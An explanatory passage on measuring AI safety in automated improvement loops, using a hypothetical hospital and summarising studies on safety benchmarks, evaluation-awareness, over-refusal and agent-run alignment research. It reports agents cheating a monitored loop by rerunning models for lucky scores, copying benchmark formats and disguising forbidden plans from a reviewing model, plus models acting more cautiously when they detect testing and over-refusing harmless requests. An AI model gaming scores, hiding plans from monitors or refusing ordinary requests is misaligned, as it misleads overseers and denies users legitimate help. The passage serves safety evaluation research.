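A frozen judge can be useful even if it is no stronger than the policy. When *DR Tulu* used its own starting model, Qwen3-8B, to write the rubrics and score answers against them, the average score rose from 53.9 to 58.3, compared with 59.6 using OpenAI's models. A frozen copy can't drift, but the policy can still learn to exploit it.

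Verifiable tasks work best as an anchor when they are part of the same output. *AudioRSI* (2026) trains a model that reasons about sound, and rewards each answer for being correct and for the share of comparisons it wins with the model itself as judge, weighting the two equally. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a wrong answer that wins every comparison can at most tie with a right answer that loses them all. The model's judgments therefore mainly affect the ranking of answers that are equally correct. This has much the same effect as counting a letter's clarity only if the dose it gives is correct.

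The doctors' judgments are the only reliable check on how well a grader scores tone itself. Before adopting a new version of its grader, the hospital should have the doctors compare about 60 pairs of letters. The letters should be recent, because a grader can agree with the doctors on last month's letters and fail on this month's. The old and new graders then judge the same pairs, and only the pairs on which the two graders disagree help the hospital choose between them. If they disagree on 12 pairs and the doctors side with the new grader on 10, luck would produce a result that good only about 2% of the time. If the doctors side with it on only 7, the hospital has no good reason to switch.

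Each change to the rubric also makes scores in the training log hard to compare, because a score of 0.7 under a stricter rubric may describe a better letter than 0.8 under the old one. Rezaei and colleagues avoided this problem by testing every model against the original human-written criteria. The hospital can do the same by using the first rubric throughout training to score letters for a fixed set of patients. It can also prevent the model that rewrites the rest of the rubric from changing the gates for dose and dangerous advice.

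## Scoring safety in an automated loop

Suppose the hospital lets patients ask the model questions about their letters, and wants a loop to make its answers safer. It collects 200 dangerous requests, such as how to get extra tablets by lying to a pharmacist, and scores the model on the share it refuses. If the score reaches 100% after some training, the model may have learned to recognise dangerous requests, or it may have learned to answer every question with "please ask your doctor", even when a patient only wants to know whether to take the tablets with food.

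### Why one safety number misleads

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a study by independent researchers and the UK AI Security Institute, tested 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Item response theory, the method from educational testing that Yazdani and colleagues applied to rubrics, gives each model an ability θ, gives each question a difficulty b and a discrimination a, and predicts

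P(safe response) = sigmoid(a × (θ − b))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty passes it half the time. The larger a is, the more sharply the chance of passing changes around that point.

The team estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, then looked for a few underlying factors that could explain the results. A single "safety" factor explained only 47% of the variation between models, while three factors explained 77%. The team interprets the three as refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. One factor fits badly, but the data don't clearly show whether there are two or three. Truthfulness had almost no correlation with refusal strictness.

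HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two of the benchmarks that reward refusing harmful requests, ranked models almost identically. Both had a strong negative correlation (−0.67 to −0.77) with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. Averaging the benchmark scores can favour a useless model. Five of the eight benchmarks reward refusing harmful requests and one penalises refusing harmless ones. On a plain average of those six, a model that refuses everything scores 5/6, or 83%, which is more than a model that handles 80% of the requests correctly on every benchmark.

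Even one benchmark can mix several qualities. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter et al., 2026) examines HELM Safety, a public leaderboard that averages several safety data sets. On three of its four refusal data sets, models passed 92% to 94% of the questions on average, so those sets barely distinguish between models. The fourth is HarmBench, where a quarter of the questions ask for copyrighted text. Treating direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context, and copyright as separate abilities predicted unseen results much better than assuming a single ability. A model can therefore raise its HarmBench score by refusing to recite song lyrics, without getting better at refusing to help with a weapon.

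Averages also hide rare but severe failures. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or only on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguish between levels of severity, so on the others, recommending a fatal dose counts the same as making a rude remark.

How often people make each type of request matters too. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of each type that a model fails to refuse by how common that type is in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful ones. Hateful requests are also almost three times as common, so the method predicts about one unrefused hateful request in 15,000 queries and one unrefused self-harm request in 90,000. The hospital would still have to decide how much worse a bad answer about self-harm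 is than a bad answer to a hateful request.

A small test can easily miss a rare failure. If a model passes all 200 of the hospital's tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). With 100,000 conversations a year, that would be 1,500 failures.

A model may also behave better when it notices it is being tested. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues simulated this by telling models they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. In some runs the models followed this instruction on every question, and in others only on one type of question or when a trigger phrase appeared. A check for improbable patterns, such as failing easy questions while passing hard ones, caught at least 80% of the cases where models followed the instruction selectively but only 35% of those where they followed it on every question, and it also flagged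 10% of ordinary models.

Comparing a model's ability with an earlier estimate caught 84% of the uniform cases. This second check is little help in an improvement loop, because the loop is meant to change the model's ability, so a difference from the earlier estimate could reflect either real improvement or caution under test. The experiment also used models following a prompt, and a model that had learned to hide the difference could be harder to catch.

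Finally, a safety score can only cover failures that someone has thought of. Yu and colleagues classified 81% of the 210 benchmarks as covering only known risks with predefined triggers, and just two as testing for entirely unforeseen behaviour. In 68%, the model answers only one message, so the test can't reveal failures that develop over a conversation.

### Ten failures and a geometric mean

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, Anthropic, August 2026) shows how a loop can deal with some of these problems. In the study, agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten failures, one at a time, in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The failures include sycophancy, deception, hallucination, privacy violations, jailbreaks (complying with a harmful request in disguise) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document or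 tool output).

Five agents work on each failure for up to 48 hours. In each turn of the loop:

1. An agent reads a shared survey of the literature and the results so far, then chooses a training method.
2. It describes the method in a short paper, before it knows the result.
3. Monitoring models check that the code matches the paper, uses no benchmark data, and doesn't copy answers from a stronger model.
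4. The agent's program trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
5. A separate evaluator scores the trained model and posts the result for all five agents.

The agents know which benchmarks count towards the score but never see the test questions. Three to five of these benchmarks measure each failure. The jailbreak benchmarks include harmful requests disguised in three different ways, so a method that defends against only one will not score well.

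The score for each benchmark is the headroom closed:

closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The loop measures progress on each benchmark as the fraction of the gap between its starting score and a perfect score of 1 that has been closed. For example, raising one hallucination benchmark from 0.577 to 0.75 would close 0.173/0.423 of the gap, or 41%. The loop maximises the geometric mean of these fractions, and the overall score is zero if any benchmark fails to improve.

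The share of headroom that the best methods closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. A poor result on one benchmark lowered the sycophancy score. The winning method closed 67.7% of the headroom on one benchmark and 33.3% on another, so its overall score of 26.4%, a geometric mean, implies only about 8% on the third. An arithmetic mean would have been about 36%.

### What happens with only one benchmark

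To test whether several benchmarks are necessary, Chen and colleagues ran a team of agents on prompt injection with only one. The winning method closed 70.9% of the headroom on that benchmark. On the main run's two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed −11.9% and 2.0%, making the model worse on one and hardly changing it on the other. It would have scored zero in the main run.

A repeat of the test on jailbreaks used three larger teams, each optimising a different benchmark. All three teams improved their scores on their own benchmarks. Each team's winning method changed the average score on the refusal benchmarks that the team hadn't optimised by less than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

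These runs also had a gate against over-refusal, which required the model to answer at least 58% of a set of harmless requests. On HarmBench, the methods that failed this gate closed 80.1% of the headroom, compared with 28.6% for those that passed. On StrongREJECT, another jailbreak benchmark, the figures were 95.2% and 43.1%. One model answered only 6% of the harmless requests. Without the gate, the loop would have kept methods that over-refuse.

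### What the capability gate lets through

In the main runs, the evaluator also tests each trained model on 300 general-knowledge questions, 200 school maths problems and 200 prompts with precise instructions about format or content. It rejects a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of these tests lies entirely below the original model's.

This gate allows large losses because, with 200 prompts, a drop has to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points before the gate rejects the method. The share of prompts on which the model followed every instruction fell in all ten main runs, and in five it fell by 9.5 to 12 points. Any one drop could be noise, but if training had no effect and each score were equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would fall only about once in 1,000 tries. The methods therefore very probably made the models worse at following instructions. Chen and colleagues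 say that the gate rules out a collapse but doesn't show that capability is unchanged.

Comparing the two models prompt by prompt could detect smaller losses without any extra tests, because both answer the same 200 prompts. Suppose the trained model fails 30 prompts that the original passed, and passes 8 that the original failed. The score drops by 11 points, which the gate might accept. But if training had made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 0.1% of the time.

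The hospital should also decide in advance how much loss it can accept. If it can tolerate a drop of three points, it needs enough test prompts to detect a drop of that size. A gate that rejects only statistically significant losses becomes more lenient as the test gets smaller, which gives a builder an incentive to test less.

### Held-out benchmarks and multi-turn audits

Each failure also has a held-out benchmark that the agents never see. For prompt injection, the held-out benchmark tests an agent that uses tools, while the optimised benchmarks use plain text. For power seeking, it is a set of new games from a benchmark the loop already optimised, so it is an easier test of whether the improvement carries over. The top-scoring method beat the original model on the held-out benchmark for all ten failures.

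The last test uses Petri, an open-source auditing tool. One model invents a scenario and talks to the target model for one, three or five turns to try to provoke the failure. Another model scores the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. Petri is a cleaner test than the held-out scores, because the team used those scores to choose which of the leading methods to audit. The chosen method did better than the original model for almost every failure and conversation length. The gains also held when the team applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

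For two failures, the team also audited methods from lower down the leaderboard, using three-turn conversations.

| Method's position on the optimised benchmarks | Petri score, deception | Petri score, prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Methods at the top of the leaderboard did little or no better in the audit than those in the middle, so much of the later improvement in score may have been specific to the benchmarks. Four methods for each of two failures are too few to rule out a slow real improvement. Still, a builder should audit several good methods rather than assume the highest-scoring one is the safest. The worst method for deception had a positive score on the benchmarks but was less safe than the untrained model in the audit.

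### The human baseline and cheating

Chen and colleagues paid 28 safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the ten failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. Each researcher had at least a year's experience and had written a paper on one of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The comparison favours the agents because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts for each failure. The geometric mean also penalises first attempts, because a method that misses one benchmark scores zero and the researcher never finds out which one it missed. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability gate and scored above zero.

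According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap on deception over several runs, while the human proposals closed an average of 20%. But the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, and they suggest that agents could find promising methods for people to refine.

The team also tested whether starting from a researcher's idea helped. The agents did about as well in 30 runs that began with one as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. All the agents had read the same survey of published research, so the result doesn't show that they could do without human research.

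A monitoring model flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model hoping for a luckier score, as some agents did in the weak-to-strong study. In ten, the agent copied a benchmark's format in its training data, and in eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewing model (some cases involved more than one of these). Only one flagged method, a lucky rerun, reached the top three for the failure it targeted, and the team reported none of the flagged methods as winners.

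An agent can inflate its score by rerunning an unchanged model and keeping the best result. If the model's scores have a standard deviation of three points, the best of ten runs will be 4.6 points too high on average. A builder can remove the incentive to rerun by retesting the leading methods on fresh questions before choosing a winner. The other types of cheating are harder to rule out. The monitor looks for them partly in the agents' written reasoning, so it could miss an agent that didn't write down what it was doing.

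### Scoring ten failures together

A method that fixes one failure may cause another, so the team also ran the loop on ten kinds of unsafe behaviour at once. Twelve agents worked for a week on the model GLM-4-32B, and another twelve on the larger Qwen2.5-72B. Here the loop optimised Petri scores directly, using 548 conversations to test each submission.

The plain geometric mean works badly with ten dimensions. The untrained models were already close to the safest possible score on most of them, and a single dimension without improvement would reduce the whole score to zero. Chen and colleagues therefore use a coverage-weighted geometric mean:

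score = (k / 10) × (geometric mean of the headroom closed on the k dimensions that improved)

The table shows the percentage of headroom closed by the winning submission for the 32B model and by the highest-scoring submission, which failed a gate.

| Dimension | Winner | Rejected submission |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 53.7 | 76.7 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 42.5 | 73.7 |
| Child safety | 37.8 | 30.9 |
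| Harassment or hate | 32.5 | 88.3 |
| Deception | 22.9 | 48.6 |
| Sycophancy or delusion | 16.7 | 64.5 |
| Emotional reliance | 14.2 | 30.2 |
| Self-harm | 13.3 | 57.8 |
| Misinformation | 11.8 | 17.8 |
| Harmful uplift (help with causing harm) | 9.4 | 43.2 |
| **Published score** | **21.61** | **48.02** |

The winner improved on all ten dimensions, so k is 10 and the coverage factor is 1. The natural logarithms of its ten percentages add up to 30.74. Dividing by 10 gives 3.074, and e^3.074 is 21.63. The published score is 21.61, and the difference comes from rounding in the table. The arithmetic mean of the ten percentages is 25.5.

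Under this formula, a small improvement can score lower than no improvement, a flaw that a builder should fix before copying it. Suppose the winner had made no progress on harmful uplift. The geometric mean of the other nine dimensions is 23.7, so the score would be 0.9 × 23.7, or 21.4, almost the same as before. If it had closed 1% of the headroom instead, the score would be only 17.3. In this example, progress on harmful uplift scores higher than no progress only once it exceeds about 8.3%.

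The formula also treats a dimension that got worse as if it had stayed the same. Harmful uplift got worse in 135 of the 340 submissions that the team scored for the 32B model. A separate gate rejects significant losses on any dimension, but it rejected only two submissions in that run. One remedy is to add the same amount, such as 10 points, to every dimension before taking an ordinary geometric mean, and to reject any submission that loses that much or more on a dimension. A small change in one dimension then changes the score only slightly, and always in the right direction.

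### How over-refusal limited the score

The submission that scored 48.02 did better than the winner on nine of the ten dimensions, but it refused too many harmless requests. The judge rated over-refusal in the same conversations on a scale from 1 to 10, with lower being better. The gate rejected a submission if the whole 95% confidence interval for its average over-refusal rating was above a threshold based on the untrained model. For the 32B model, that threshold was 1.024. This submission was rejected because it averaged 1.871, with an interval from 1.719 to 2.028.

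Over-refusal contributed to 69 of the 73 rejections for the 32B model and was the only reason for 63. Every submission that scored between 21.61 and 48.02 failed the over-refusal gate. For the 72B model, the best accepted score was 38.66, and all 12 rejected submissions that scored higher had refused too much. Trade-offs between the ten dimensions were common but small, and nine of the ten best accepted submissions for the 32B model improved every dimension. The main conflict was between safety and helpfulness.

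Both winners only just passed the gate. The 32B winner averaged 1.047, above the line, but passed because its interval reached down to 1.024. The 72B winner passed by 0.001. A loop that picks the highest score from hundreds of submissions tends to choose one that gives up as much helpfulness as the gate allows, or one that passed by luck. The hospital should retest its winner on new harmless questions, such as whether patients can drink coffee with their tablets.

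*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), an earlier loop from Anthropic's fellows programme, divides the goals differently. Its agent has to bring the failure rate below 5% and lose no more than one point on capability tests, while keeping false refusals as low as possible. For every group of harmful test requests, the system generates similar-looking harmless ones. On new types of sycophancy test, its trained model failed 5.3% of the time and was too defensive on 1.1% of the harmless requests. This design suits a hospital that can say what failure rate it would accept, because refusing more does not help the loop meet its goals once it reaches that rate.

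### The trial on an early Claude Opus 4.8

All these target models were weaker than the agents that trained them. Chen and colleagues also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a model that scores slightly higher than Sonnet 5 on a general capabilities index (158 against 156). The checkpoint had some initial training on alignment data, but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training.

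The agent could create training data but not change the training method. It optimised for a Petri audit of all ten failures. Gates rejected any solution that significantly worsened one of the failures, increased over-refusal, or made the model more likely to notice that it was being tested. The agent tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Claude Opus 4.8.

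This is an impressive result for so little data, but it doesn't show that 2,400 examples can replace most of Anthropic's alignment training. The loop optimised for scores on the same kind of audit that produced the 65%, so that figure is a development score. The released model's training also had to cover problems the trial didn't measure, such as political bias. The team also didn't test whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which could undo it.

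Restricting the agent to training data may also have held it back. In a separate experiment on sycophancy in a small model, agents that could use only ordinary fine-tuning on examples closed at most 6% of the headroom. When the agents could also train the model to match a teacher version of itself, they closed 18.7%, and without restrictions they closed 26.4%. The experiment covered only one failure, with one run per condition, so the results may not apply to a model like Opus 4.8.

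### Research that people can't judge reliably

These loops work on failures that somebody has already built a test for. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute argue that much of alignment research is different, because it includes tasks that have no clear criteria for success and whose results people systematically misjudge. They call these "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks".

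One such task is deciding what a test result means. Developers can't safely give a very capable model the chance to do serious harm and see what it does, so they measure something else, such as its honesty in a simulated conversation. Someone then has to judge how well that predicts the model's behaviour in more dangerous situations. No benchmark can settle this, because the judgement is about whether the benchmark measures the right thing.

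Another difficulty is combining evidence. Suppose ten studies each conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If instead they can be wrong only because of one shared assumption, the chance is 10%. A reviewer who missed the shared assumption would be far too confident, even if every study reported its own uncertainty correctly.

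People make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect them to be harder to find in research by AI agents, even if the agents aren't sabotaging it. Training on human approval teaches agents to produce work that looks right to reviewers, so the errors that remain will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make, and copies of one model are likely to share blind spots. In most fields, later experiments eventually expose errors, but in alignment that experiment might be the release of a dangerous model.

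Chen and colleagues reply that their task is comparatively safe to automate because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". They accept that their results may not carry over to research that people can't supervise reliably.

The reply is convincing for the choice between two training methods, where the agents can't simply persuade a reviewer to accept a bad one. But people still had to choose the benchmarks, set the gates and decide how well a better audit score predicts behavior in ordinary use. The checks also share some of the weaknesses that Bowkis and colleagues describe. Claude models proposed the methods, reviewed the code, conducted the audits and judged the conversations. If Claude models tend to overlook a certain kind of deception, several of these checks could all miss it. The benchmarks scored by fixed rules provide some independent evidence,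 and an auditor and judge from another company would provide more.

The disagreement therefore depends on how many serious failures people can turn into good tests. If they can write tests for most of them, loops like this one could take over much of the work. If the most dangerous failures have no tests, the loop will speed up the easier part and may make a model look safer than it is. Human approval is a poor substitute for the missing tests, because experienced researchers often disagree about which of two safety proposals is better.

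Bowkis and colleagues suggest that developers could either train agents on similar tasks that are easier to check and hope that the skill carries over, or break a hard judgement into smaller ones that people can make reliably. Neither method is ready, because the first needs a way to confirm that the skill has carried over, and the second still requires someone to combine the smaller judgements when their errors are related.

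Chen and colleagues propose a system that turns a few examples of a new or rare failure into a realistic test. The hospital can do this by hand. If a doctor finds that the model told a patient with a head injury to keep taking blood thinners and wait until morning, the staff can write 20 variations on that conversation. They should also write 20 similar conversations in which waiting is the right advice, so that a model can't pass by sending everyone to the emergency department. They should keep some of both sets outside the loop. These tests won't reveal new kinds of failure, so doctors also need to keep reading ordinary conversations that no test has flagged.
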